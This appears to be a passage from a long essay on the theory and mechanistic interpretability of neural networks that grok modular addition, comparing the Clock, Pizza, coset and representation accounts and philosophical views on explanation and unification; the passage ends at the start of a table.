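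Early training is also linked to the margin. When all the logits are near zero, lowering the ordinary loss is almost the same as raising the correct logit above the average logit, which is nearly the quantity maximized in the first half of Morwani and colleagues' proof. That quantity does not depend on which frequency the network uses, as the averages for 3 + 6 show, so this early stage gives no advantage to using a variety of frequencies. A wide network still develops a variety because different frequencies win in different hidden units.

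The assumptions are again strong. The equations apply to squared units, small initial weights and the full addition table, and the first proofs start each unit with only one frequency. He et al. report that squared units cause problems in practice because a few well-aligned units grow so fast that they dominate the output, and they use ReLU in most of their experiments.

With ReLU, a unit that starts with one frequency leaks slightly into multiples of it, and the leak weakens with the square of the multiple. In He and colleagues' experiment, the input weights picked up only odd multiples, while the output weights picked up even ones too. Their formal statement instead restricts the output weights to odd multiples, but a direct calculation agrees with the experiment. Square waves contain only odd multiples of one frequency, so the leak may partly explain why Swaroop found input weights that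 looked like square waves in ReLU networks. Swaroop suggests that training may settle on the more accurate shape, which is a square wave for ReLU units and a cosine for squared units. Both explanations could be true, but only the leak follows from the equations of training.

### Grokking in the same framework

For grokking itself, He and colleagues rely on measurements rather than proofs. They trained a network on 75 percent of the addition table for p = 23, with a weight decay of 2, and describe three stages.

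The first stage is memorization. The network begins with pairs that appear in the training set in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. While it learns these, its accuracy on training pairs that appear in only one order falls to zero, and it memorizes those afterwards. Test accuracy reaches about 70 percent because the network treats both inputs alike, so it gives 8 + 3 the answer it has stored for 3 + 8. It still fails on pairs it has seen in neither order, so it hasn't generalized. Frequencies already compete inside the hidden units at this stage, and the result is a distorted version of the wave solution that fits the training set.

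In the second stage, the winning frequency in each unit keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others, and test loss falls sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so low that it barely counteracts weight decay. Weight decay then slowly removes what is left of the other frequencies, and test accuracy gradually rises to 100 percent.

This resembles the account by Nanda and colleagues, except that a rough form of the final solution exists by the end of memorization, and the weights keep growing during the sharp fall in test loss, as they did at the start of generalization in Gromov's networks. It matters more to the case for theory that the three stages are an interpretation of curves, as the original phases were. The equations describe the beginning of training on complete data, and He and colleagues don't derive from them how long the delay should last.

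### Getting the waves from the data

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* raises a fair objection to the analysis by He and colleagues, which begins by writing the weights as sums of waves. They had reason to do this only because reverse engineers had already found waves. A derivation from first principles should produce the waves without assuming them.

The alternative starts by counting, for each value of the first number, how often each combination of second number and answer occurs in the training data. In modular addition, if the first number is 5, the answer is always the second number moved 5 places around the circle, so the counts for each first number amount to a shift. A shift changes only a wave's phase, not its frequency or strength, which makes the waves common eigenvectors of all the shifts.

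These shifts appear in the leading terms of the training equations when the weights are small. Rewriting the weights in terms of waves then splits the equations into a separate set for each frequency, and the competition follows much as before. Weight decay adds a threshold by shrinking a hidden unit to almost nothing unless it starts growing quickly enough.

Researchers need to know only the data to repeat the procedure for another task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* does so for XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and returns a 1 wherever they differ. For the numbers 0 to 63, the common eigenvectors are two-valued patterns called Hadamard patterns. Networks trained on XOR did develop hidden units that each concentrated on a single Hadamard pattern, with the same pattern in their input and output weights. This is better evidence for a theory than another derivation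 of the waves, because here researchers can use the theory to work out what to look for. XOR is also a group operation, and for XOR the building blocks in Morwani and colleagues' result for groups are the same Hadamard patterns, so two quite different arguments lead to the same prediction.

The theory also predicts which activation functions will work. The important term comes from the function's curvature near zero. Tanh has no curvature there, and tanh networks generalized poorly, while networks with squared units generalized well. ReLU networks generalize too, but the main argument does not directly apply to them because ReLU has a kink at zero.

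The most direct test compared real training with the simplified equations from the same initial weights, for P = 7 and 50 hidden units. About half of the units settled on a dominant frequency, and for 93 percent of those, the equations predicted the frequency that real training produced. That is far better than chance, which is about a third with only three frequencies, but the network was very small. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* does not claim that the approximation stays valid throughout training, and the important events in grokking come late.

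### Five frequencies or fifty-six

For P = 113, the margin theorem calls for all 56 frequencies. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used only five.

In the simpler theory, leaving out frequencies clearly raises the loss. For p = 23, with 128 hidden units and a fixed strength per unit, He and colleagues calculated a loss of 1.64 with one frequency, about 0.03 with four, and less than 10⁻¹⁴ with all eleven.

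*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) narrowed down where the difference comes from. Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer learn a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, as the theorem requires. Adding either a trainable lookup table or more hidden layers cuts that number drastically, and it then grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the modulus. Attention therefore isn't necessary for the effect.

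They also proved that a few frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin. By their formula, four frequencies picked at random for a modulus of 113, each with a strength of 1, have at least an even chance of producing a margin above 0.4. So the five frequencies the transformer uses are workable, but the proof doesn't explain why training stops at five when 56 would give a larger margin for the same total strength.

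Part of the answer may be that the transformer's hidden units all depend on one lookup table. Once the table has lost a frequency, no later part of the network can use it. In a one-hot network, each hidden unit has its own input weights and can settle on its own frequency.

The result may also depend on how weight size is measured. Doubling all the weights of a squared unit multiplies both its output and the theorem's cubic measure by eight. Dividing a given strength among more units therefore leaves that measure unchanged, so a network can use all the frequencies without increasing it. Ordinary weight decay penalizes squared weights, which could change the result, as a rough calculation shows if each frequency passes through its own chain of weight matrices. In a ReLU network with two matrices, dividing the strength among more frequencies still doesn't increase the penalty, and all 56 frequencies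 achieve a given margin with less than half the squared weight that five need. A trainable lookup table adds a third matrix. One strong chain then needs less squared weight than several weak ones with the same total strength, and five equal frequencies achieve the margin with about a quarter less squared weight than 56.

This ignores a good deal, including how real hidden units share weights and the slight difference between AdamW's weight decay and a penalty on squared weights. But it suggests that the disagreement may lie in the theorem's assumptions rather than in the idea that training favours large margins. Someone would still have to prove it for a transformer, allowing for strong weight decay and a finite training run.

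### What the theorists concede

Simon and colleagues place the work on modular arithmetic among several lines of research on solvable nonlinear networks, each of which captures part of how such networks learn, and acknowledge that "no unified framework has emerged". The first of their ten open problems is to find solvable models of learning that are both deep and nonlinear. Of the two best-understood kinds of model, deep linear networks can't compute nonlinear functions of their inputs, and networks that stay close to their initial weights don't learn new features, which a network needs to do here.

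Simon and colleagues also concede that they expect their theory to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". They accept this in exchange for a simple picture of the networks that people care about. Addition modulo 113 is a small, handcrafted task. A mature learning mechanics might predict the average behaviour of very large networks but never account for the five frequencies in the network that learned this task.

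That would make grokking an odd example to showcase the theory. The comparison with hydrogen doesn't help, because quantum mechanics does apply to hydrogen. Simon and colleagues mention in a footnote that one might require any complete theory of deep learning to cover the simple solved cases, which is in tension with their willingness to leave small cases out. If the theory doesn't have to cover modular addition, the derivations can still suggest ideas for larger networks, but they are weak evidence that one theory will unite everything.

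### Reduction, mosaic or neither

For the simplest networks, the result is close to a reduction. Theorists can derive single-frequency hidden units and the relation between their phases, which others had found by inspecting weights, from the architecture, the data and a rule for training or for choosing among solutions. Oppenheim and Putnam, however, meant by reduction the explanation of a whole by its smaller parts. The work on training dynamics instead explains the trained network by how it developed during training, and the margin theorem explains it only by the fact that one solution is better than the others.

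For the transformer, Craver's mosaic is the better description. Theory explains why the network uses waves and gives the condition on the phases. Reverse engineering found the number of frequencies and the attention heads that form some of the products, and no derivation so far yields either. The disagreement over the number of frequencies worked as a constraint in a mosaic should, because it led researchers to examine the lookup table and the depth of the network.

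The derivations also provide a more independent check than the progress measures do. A theorem about margins uses no weights from a trained network, so its agreement with the measured waves doesn't come from measuring everything through the same transform. The check is still only partly independent, because most of the theorists already knew the result they were trying to derive. This is less of a problem for the XOR result.

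Simon and colleagues themselves ask only for a partnership, in which the study of training does for interpretability what evolution does for biology. Evolution explains why animals have hearts, but people still had to dissect hearts to learn how they pump. In another footnote they liken the physics, biology and psychology of networks to Marr's three levels, with learning mechanics at the level of physical implementation. That comparison fits less well, because learning mechanics is mostly about training, which Marr's levels leave out.

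The claim that theory unites everything is weakest for the delay before generalization. The strongest theorems assume that the training set contains the whole addition table, which leaves no unseen examples on which a network could generalize late.

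## The case that only small, regular tasks permit it

Reverse engineers and theorists both made progress on modular addition, but that task has one exact rule. Their explanations may join only because the task is so small and regular. The best support for this view is an argument by the philosopher David Freeborn in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, a preprint for a 2026 conference. He argues that a network normally handles its task with a patchwork of partial solutions and reaches a single general solution only under special conditions.

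### Why patchwork is the default

Freeborn compares a student who memorizes sums one by one with a student who learns to carry digits. The memorizer may pass a test, but knowing that 7 + 5 is 12 doesn't help her with 8 + 5. Freeborn borrows a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part doesn't support the others. The P = 113 network is monstrous at epoch 1,400, because a correct answer to 20 + 30 gives no reason to expect one on an unseen sum. After it groks, one correct answer is evidence for the rest, since the same rotations produce them all.

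Freeborn gives three reasons to expect patchwork:

- It is available. A large network has enough weights to treat different inputs separately, and ordinary networks can fit even random labels perfectly.
- Training tends to reach it first. Each small gradient step can improve the answers to a few inputs without connecting them to any others.
- It is stable. Once the training answers are right, the training loss gives the network little reason to reorganize.

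A unified solution therefore needs some continuing pressure toward simplicity, such as weight decay, and a task with a simple regularity that the network can represent. Freeborn adds, more tentatively, that the inputs should be encoded in a way that preserves the regularity. He describes only a tendency. Engineers can also build known symmetries into a network, which rules out many patchwork solutions.

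The evidence is strongest for availability. Whether patchwork comes first depends on the setup. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks generalized without delay when trained on 60 percent of the pairs. In a longer paper, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn trained a two-layer transformer on the same share, and it memorized first. On stability, he cites Power and colleagues for the claim that a network without weight decay keeps memorizing indefinitely, but their best-known run generalized without it. His argument requires only some source of pressure, though, and weight decay isn't the only candidate.

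### Changing the table

The condition about regularity is easier to test, because researchers can keep the same type of network and change the table it learns. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. A Latin square is a table in which every answer occurs exactly once in each row and column, as in the modular addition table.

They took addition modulo 97 and shuffled the row numbers, the column numbers and the answers. The resulting table looks random, and written as a polynomial it has 9,118 of a possible 9,409 terms, about as many as a truly irregular table. Yet all 30 networks trained on shuffled addition memorized and then generalized, with a median accuracy of 100 percent on unseen cells. The 24 networks trained on irregular tables each got less than 0.14 percent of the unseen cells right. Networks can do worse than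 guessing in this way because repeating an answer from the same row or column is always wrong.

No method could do well on most irregular tables. For P = 113, the answers to the 3,830 or so training pairs contain at most about 26,000 bits. Picking out one Latin square from all those of this size takes at least 50,000 bits, by the lower bound that Gu and colleagues use, so the training answers can't determine the rest of the table. Gu and colleagues use this kind of counting to prove that, for a random Latin square, any learner's chance of reaching a fixed accuracy tends to zero as the table grows.

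For addition they prove the opposite. They study the smallest-weight solutions that get every training pair right by a set margin, an idealization of where long training with weight decay ends. As P grows, with a fixed share of the table used for training, even the worst of these solutions gets nearly all the unseen sums right. The proof uses rotations to limit the size of the weights. A network can add with a number of frequencies that grows only as fast as log P, so the smallest solution can't have larger weights than that network. There are too few essentially different networks that are this small and confidently wrong on a sizeable share of the table for one of them to fit a random training set by luck.

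This supports Freeborn for one kind of task. For addition, regularity and pressure toward small weights are together enough for generalization, at least for large P and at the idealized end of training. The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches that point, or that every smallest solution uses rotations.

The same work helps with a weakness in Freeborn's thesis. He doesn't define "simple regularity", and if the only sign of one is that networks learn it, the thesis is true by definition. Formula length is a poor guide to simplicity. Power and colleagues' networks never generalized on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which takes one line to write, while networks readily learn shuffled addition, whose formula has thousands of terms. A better criterion, from Gu and colleagues, is whether some network with small enough weights gets the whole table right by a clear margin, which a theorist can check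 without training anything. Gu and colleagues prove that this is sufficient for large tables and conjecture that, for Latin squares, something close to it is also necessary.

Regularity also comes in degrees. In one of their tables with 64 numbers, each number has a two-valued part and a 32-valued part. The two-valued parts add modulo 2, while the 32-valued parts combine by an irregular table. After training on about 30 percent of the cells, the networks typically got the two-valued part of the answer right more than 98 percent of the time, but they got the complete answer right no more often than by chance. Much of the missing part could have been recovered from the training set, because each entry of the irregular table occurs in four cells, and roughly two thirds of the unseen cells shared an irregular-table entry with a training cell. A network can therefore miss a regularity that is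 present, and it can have a general rule for one part of its task and none for the rest.

### Can an explanation of a network unify?

Freeborn offers his thesis as a way to resolve a dispute about Philip Kitcher's account of explanation. Kitcher held that science improves understanding by deriving many facts from the same few patterns of argument, leaving fewer facts to accept without explanation. A pattern is an argument with blanks, plus instructions for filling them. In Newton's mechanics, the blanks are for masses, positions, velocities and forces, and one set of patterns covers planets, projectiles and tides. Patterns unify well if they are few, cover many phenomena and strictly limit what can go in the blanks. Without such limits, the bare forms of logic would count as unifying almost everything.

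Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, applies this standard to a network that rates the density of breast tissue in medical images. Adrian Erasmus, T. D. P. Brunet and Eyal Fisher had argued that one can explain the network's output by deducing it from the weights and the pixels, however many weights there are. Prasetya answers that such a deduction doesn't unify anything, because it covers only one kind of image and needs a separate premise for every weight. Prasetya allows an exception if someone can derive the weights from a smaller set of principles.

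In their reply, *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) insist that an explanation that unifies little is still an explanation. They add that unification is a property of whole theories. In their view, research on networks already has some of it, because researchers study many networks with the same methods, such as gradient descent and approximating a network by a decision tree.

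The point about unimpressive explanations seems right. *Unification and Explanation* (Schurz, 2014) likewise treats unification, along with causality, as a typical virtue of explanations, but neither necessary nor sufficient. By that standard, the ablations of the P = 113 network would have explanatory value even if they unified nothing. The point about shared methods is weaker. Putting two organisms under the same microscope doesn't unify them, and the decision trees that approximate two networks may have nothing in common. Gradient descent is the better example, because theorists use it as a premise in derivations.

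The P = 113 network meets Prasetya's demand for few premises fairly well, since five cosines nearly reproduce its logits. But nobody has derived its weights, and sums modulo 113 span a narrower range of phenomena than breast scans do. A theory that covers many tasks, such as Morwani and colleagues' result for groups, is closer to what Kitcher wanted.

Freeborn thinks Prasetya is right about typical networks, which are patchworks, and Erasmus and Brunet are right about those with a simple internal structure. This changes the subject slightly, because Erasmus and Brunet defended people's explanations of networks and didn't argue that any network has a unified solution inside it. Prasetya also moves between asking whether people can explain the network and asking whether the network itself supplies unifying explanations of what it classifies.

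### A unified network and a joined explanation

Freeborn's thesis concerns whether the network's own solution is unified, which is a separate question from whether researchers' explanations of the network are joined. To reach the sceptical conclusion from that thesis, one must also assume that researchers can join their explanations only if the network's solution is unified.

Shuffled addition shows that a unified solution isn't enough for a joined explanation. Shuffling only rearranges the rows of the lookup tables and the output weights, so the network can use the same rotations as before. But someone who applied the Fourier transform to the numbers in their new order would probably see strength at nearly every frequency and conclude that the network had memorized the answers. They would have to discover the hidden order before defining anything like restricted loss.

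A joined explanation doesn't seem to require a unified solution either, at least in Craver's sense of joining. His examples come from the brain, which is not a single simple mechanism. If a network had fifty partial rules, each for a different range of inputs, researchers could find the parts that carry out one rule, trace their growth during training, and predict which answers would fail without them. They would then have to repeat this for the other forty-nine rules and work out how the rules interact. The resulting explanation could pass the tests of constraint, intervention and independent evidence, but it would disappoint Kitcher, and it would also disappoint Levy unless the same rules turned up in other networks.

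*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a partial example in CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake. This explanation connects parts to behaviour in a network with no simple overall rule, but it leaves out the training history. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by combining several methods of discovery, and they accept that this takes more time and labour.

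The premise is roughly true for Kitcher's kind of unity and false for Craver's. Patchwork makes a joined explanation take more work, but it doesn't make one impossible. In a very large network, it might still take so much work that the sceptic is right in practice.

### What made the work easy

Several features of modular addition kept the expense low for Nanda and colleagues:

- The network has only one task, so they didn't have to separate the parts used for addition from parts that do other jobs.
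- The network solves the task with a single circuit, repeated at each key frequency.
- The set of inputs is finite and small enough to check in full. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions.
- The task has a known symmetry. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged, so a network that has learned the rule should give both pairs nearly the same logits.
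- The researchers had a known basis in which to look, namely the Fourier waves.

The symmetry helps both the network and the researchers, while the small input set and the known basis mainly help the researchers. A larger task could therefore be regular enough for a network to solve neatly and still be very hard for people to explain.

Researchers can sometimes find the right basis later. Freeborn recounts how a team trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello and then looked for the state of the board in its internal activity. They needed a fairly complicated detector to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Nanda later found that a much simpler detector worked if the pieces were classified instead by whether they belonged to the player about to move. For modular addition, the mathematics of the right basis was already in textbooks.

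Even with these advantages, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort. They concede that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task. They think researchers will need to automate the analysis and find measures that don't depend on the task before the approach can scale to larger models, which use more and larger circuits.

### Modular addition as a model organism

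Freeborn accepts that modular addition is unusually clean but argues that this makes it useful as a model organism, just as fruit flies are useful to biologists even though most animals don't resemble them. He says the difference between patchwork and a unified solution is easy to see in modular addition. The pressures toward patchwork also exist in larger tasks, he argues, but the difference is much harder to detect there.

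Biologists can choose an organism for convenience, but they need another reason to apply the results to other species. That reason is usually shared ancestry, direct comparison, or both. Findings about CREB in mice are relevant to people because both species inherited the protein from a common ancestor, and researchers can check whether the human version has the same function. Even so, drugs that work in mice often fail in people.

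Networks share methods of construction rather than ancestors. Most consist of similar layers, and engineers train nearly all of them by some form of gradient descent. These similarities give some support for extending claims about training from one network to another, such as the claim that a general solution can grow while the test score stays flat. They give no reason to expect rotations elsewhere, because the rotations come from the symmetry of modular addition.

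The modular addition results also can't show how often networks reach unified solutions, since researchers kept returning to the task partly because networks solve it in a way that people can recognize. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that training can leave a network's knowledge in fractured and entangled pieces. Cleanup might repair such fractures, but how often it does so in practice is an open question, and it may need just the right weight decay and amount of data.

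Directly comparing a small network with a large one is circular. To confirm that the large network works like the small one, researchers have to know how the large one works, which is what they hoped to learn from the small one. Biologists can often avoid this problem by comparing only the steps of a mechanism where the two species are most likely to differ. Researchers could similarly check one step in a larger network, such as whether removing certain components improves its answers to unseen cases before its overall performance rises. They wouldn't need to know the complete algorithm, but they would need a way to tell general components from memorizing ones, and restricted loss does this only when they know the key frequencies.

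Another option is to depart from the fully regular case in small steps, as Gu and colleagues did with their partly irregular tables. An irregular component was enough to change the outcome, even though the researchers had designed the table and knew where its regularity was. Freeborn instead compares modular addition with arithmetic in language models, which seem to rely on many partial rules. The two cases differ in data, number encoding and network size, so the comparison can't show which of his conditions made the difference.

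## Whether networks trained on the task share one algorithm

The network with P = 113 adds by rotation. If a network with slightly different attention adds by an unrelated method, the explanation that joins algorithm, training and delay may apply to only one design. Many unrelated solutions to even this task would also give the sceptics a good argument. If the networks instead use variants of one procedure, the explanation applies to a kind of network, which is closer to the recurring patterns that Levy wants from science.

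### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave a and b the same fixed attention weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, but only the one with ordinary attention then worked like a Clock. Zhong and colleagues call the other network's method the Pizza.

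The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between two positions on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3 is 4, and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The hours 12 and 4 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the same direction but nearer the centre. The hours 6 and 10 add up to 16, which is also 4 on the clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All the pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The points closest to a given line form two opposite pizza slices.

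With w as before, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

The bracket gives a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front sets the distance from the centre, and when it is negative the midpoint falls on the opposite side. To get the answer, the network has to double the angle and remove the sign. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU units can produce an absolute value. The logit at one frequency is then approximately

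|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. In the networks with squared units that He and colleagues studied, this factor is squared. The Clock has to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) both have the centre as their midpoint, although their sums differ. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. Zhong and colleagues also found extra circles at twice the main frequencies, where nearly opposite numbers lie close together. Each extra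 circle adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)), which helps the correct answer most when a and b are nearly opposite.

### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

A network that uses only the average of two vectors should react the same way to a small change in either of them. Zhong and colleagues compared the effects of such changes on the logits. The similarity was 99 percent in the network with fixed attention and 33 percent in the other. They also measured how much the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between a and b, on a scale where 0 means it depends only on that distance. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85.

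They then removed most of the circles from the lookup tables. With a single circle, the network with fixed attention got 32.8 percent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, as expected if it uses the Pizza algorithm. With three circles it got 91.4 percent right, while the network with ordinary attention got 100 percent. With one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. Yip and colleagues found that the extra circles can make a Pizza network's complete logits fit the Clock formula better, so removing them matters for this comparison.

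### More attention, more Clock

To study the change from one method to the other, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with a mixture of fixed and ordinary attention, set by an "attention rate" from 0 (fully fixed) to 1 (ordinary). Networks with circular lookup tables mostly used the Pizza at low rates and the Clock at high ones, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width improves the hidden layer more than it improves attention.

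Some networks near the transition may use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others. The P = 113 network may be one of them, because at three of its five key frequencies the attention heads mostly just add the waves of a and b, which is the first step of the Pizza.

The Clock and the Pizza may not be the only methods. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 percent of the networks with two to four layers, had lookup tables that passed a strict test for circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later research. But the test probably makes the networks look more varied than they are, because it requires each of the table's four main directions to follow almost exactly one wave. A network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail the test even if it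 still added with waves.

### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. How the steps are bracketed doesn't matter, one member leaves everything unchanged, and every member has another that undoes it. Another example is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the network's task as completing the group's multiplication table, which has 14,400 entries for these rearrangements.

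A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of a circle. For permutations, one simple representation assigns 1 to those produced by an even number of swaps and −1 to those produced by an odd number. Another, called the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. Representations that can't be split into smaller ones are called irreducible, and they have the same role here as frequencies do in modular addition.

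Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group:

- Look up the matrices for a and b.
- Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combination of a and b.
- For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal entries.

The trace of the matrix product is highest when c is correct, because the matrices then multiply to the identity. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

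In the paper's main network, which learned to combine permutations of five objects, the formula with just the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the test loss by 70 percent. Removing the part of the hidden layer's output that matched the standard representation of the answer raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

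Chughtai and colleagues tested for universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal structures. They trained transformers and simpler networks on seven groups, with four random starts each. They concluded that all the networks used the proposed algorithm, but with different representations. Among 50 networks that learned permutations of five objects, most used the sign and standard representations, some used others, and the number of representations varied. They call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks draw on a shared family of circuits, and against strong universality, in which they would develop the same circuits every time. Someone who knows the family can therefore list the circuits a new network might contain, but must examine the network to find out which it has.

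### Cosets in permutation networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on permutations and came to a different conclusion. They found that the hidden units sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that follow from the group's structure. For example, the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset.

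Suppose a hidden unit detects whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to some intermediate place, and the second moves whatever is in one particular place to place 5. If these two places are the same, object 1 ends up in place 5. The unit's input weights give each place a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, for the first permutation and the opposite number for the second, so the two numbers cancel exactly when the places match.

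If the total isn't zero, object 1 doesn't end up in place 5, and the unit can raise the logits of the permutations that put object 1 elsewhere. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so a partner unit with the signs reversed has to handle those. There are 25 combinations of an object and a place, and together they identify every permutation. This method looks up and compares places without multiplying matrices.

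Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. In the great majority of hidden units, the inputs were almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. Several interventions had the effects this account predicts. Reversing the signs of the weights for both permutations changed nothing, since opposite numbers still cancel, but reversing them for only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, because each unit could then respond to negative totals too.

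Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues also fits their own account. For example, the logits correlate with the matrix formula, but they would also do so if the network only counted how many cosets contain both the candidate and the correct answer. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

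### How both sides were partly right

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both sets of observations. It is easiest to picture with four objects placed at the corners of a tetrahedron. Each permutation of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, described by a three-by-three matrix. A hidden unit's input weight for each permutation measures how far one chosen corner lies along a fixed direction after the permutation moves the tetrahedron.

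That weight comes from the entries of a representation's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also has the coset pattern, because it is the same for all permutations that send the chosen corner to the same place. The same idea applies to five objects, except that the corners lie in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues prove that input weights with both properties must have this corner structure, although neither property is enough alone.

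They also worked out how the units combine, which both earlier accounts had left unclear. A complete circuit has at least one unit for each pair of corners, and each unit's output weights follow the same two corners as its input weights. This explains why networks learned the standard four-dimensional representation much more often than another that Chughtai and colleagues had expected to be equally common. A circuit for the standard representation needs 25 units because its smallest set of corners has five members, whereas the other's smallest set has ten, so its circuit needs 100.

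A proof of accuracy based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, whereas the proof based on corners worked for roughly half of them. In some of the others, the direction that was supposed to be fixed varied from unit to unit, and these networks had higher losses and larger weights, perhaps because training had got stuck in a worse solution. Some lacked units for certain pairs of corners. All 100 had the same design and task, so some of the variety comes from the random start alone.

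Theory also gives some support to the idea that representations are the basic ingredients. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how training produces them in general groups. It makes the strong assumptions that the network trains on the complete table and learns its features before adjusting their strengths.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues claim that a single abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, underlies the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions of deeper networks. The original theorem shows how to reconstruct a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

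Exact cosets need a modulus with factors, and 113 is prime, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. A hidden unit whose input is a wave responds to one stretch of that circle. At another frequency the numbers are in a different order, so the corresponding stretch contains different ones. With enough frequencies, only the correct answer is in the right stretch every time. The algorithm uses random frequencies, and their number grows as the logarithm of the modulus. Each frequency has units that pick out the approximate cosets containing the answer, though the weights can do this in different ways.

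McCracken and colleagues tested fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers, using both fixed and ordinary attention and both prime and composite moduli. When they replaced first-layer units with single waves and units in later layers with sums of waves, accuracy stayed at 100 percent across a wide range of training settings. With the composite modulus 66, every type of network favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which is the most specific evidence for a link with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. But in their early experiments, networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that gave no exact cosets, and this led them to an approximate version of the theorem.

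The claim is weaker than it sounds. The paper proves that first-layer units respond only on approximate cosets, but acknowledges that this holds for any unit that follows a wave. Its definition also allows an approximate coset to be almost any size. The experiments therefore mainly show that the units follow waves, which is a real regularity but not a complete algorithm. Describing the later layers of deeper transformers also required waves in a + b.

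McCracken and colleagues extend the claim to permutations by citing the coset account of Stander and colleagues as a refutation of the matrix account. The work of Wu and colleagues suggests that this relies too heavily on one side of the dispute. Addition and permutations are also only two kinds of group. McCracken and colleagues present the extension to all groups as a conjecture, and nobody has tested it on the groups in between.

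### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time, updating an internal state after each, and has no attention heads to combine a and b. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one on addition modulo 113 with 30 percent of the pairs, as Nanda and colleagues had done with their transformer. The network used the same six frequencies in its lookup table, internal states and output weights. Other runs, some with more data, used between six and eight frequencies.

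Removing any single frequency from the output weights left accuracy above 99 percent. Accuracy fell to 87 percent with three removed, 28 percent with four, and chance with all six. This fits the idea that the frequencies contribute to the answer in parallel.

Rangamani also found that the final state contained cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at each frequency, with relative errors of less than 2 percent. That counts against a pure Pizza algorithm, whose extra factor would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained. But Rangamani does not explain how the network forms the products needed to turn separate waves in a and b into waves in a+b, using only two updates with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The recurrent network and the transformer therefore have the same inputs and outputs, but may use different steps to get from one to the other.

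### How much detail counts

Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail one includes in the description.

| Description | What it covers | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
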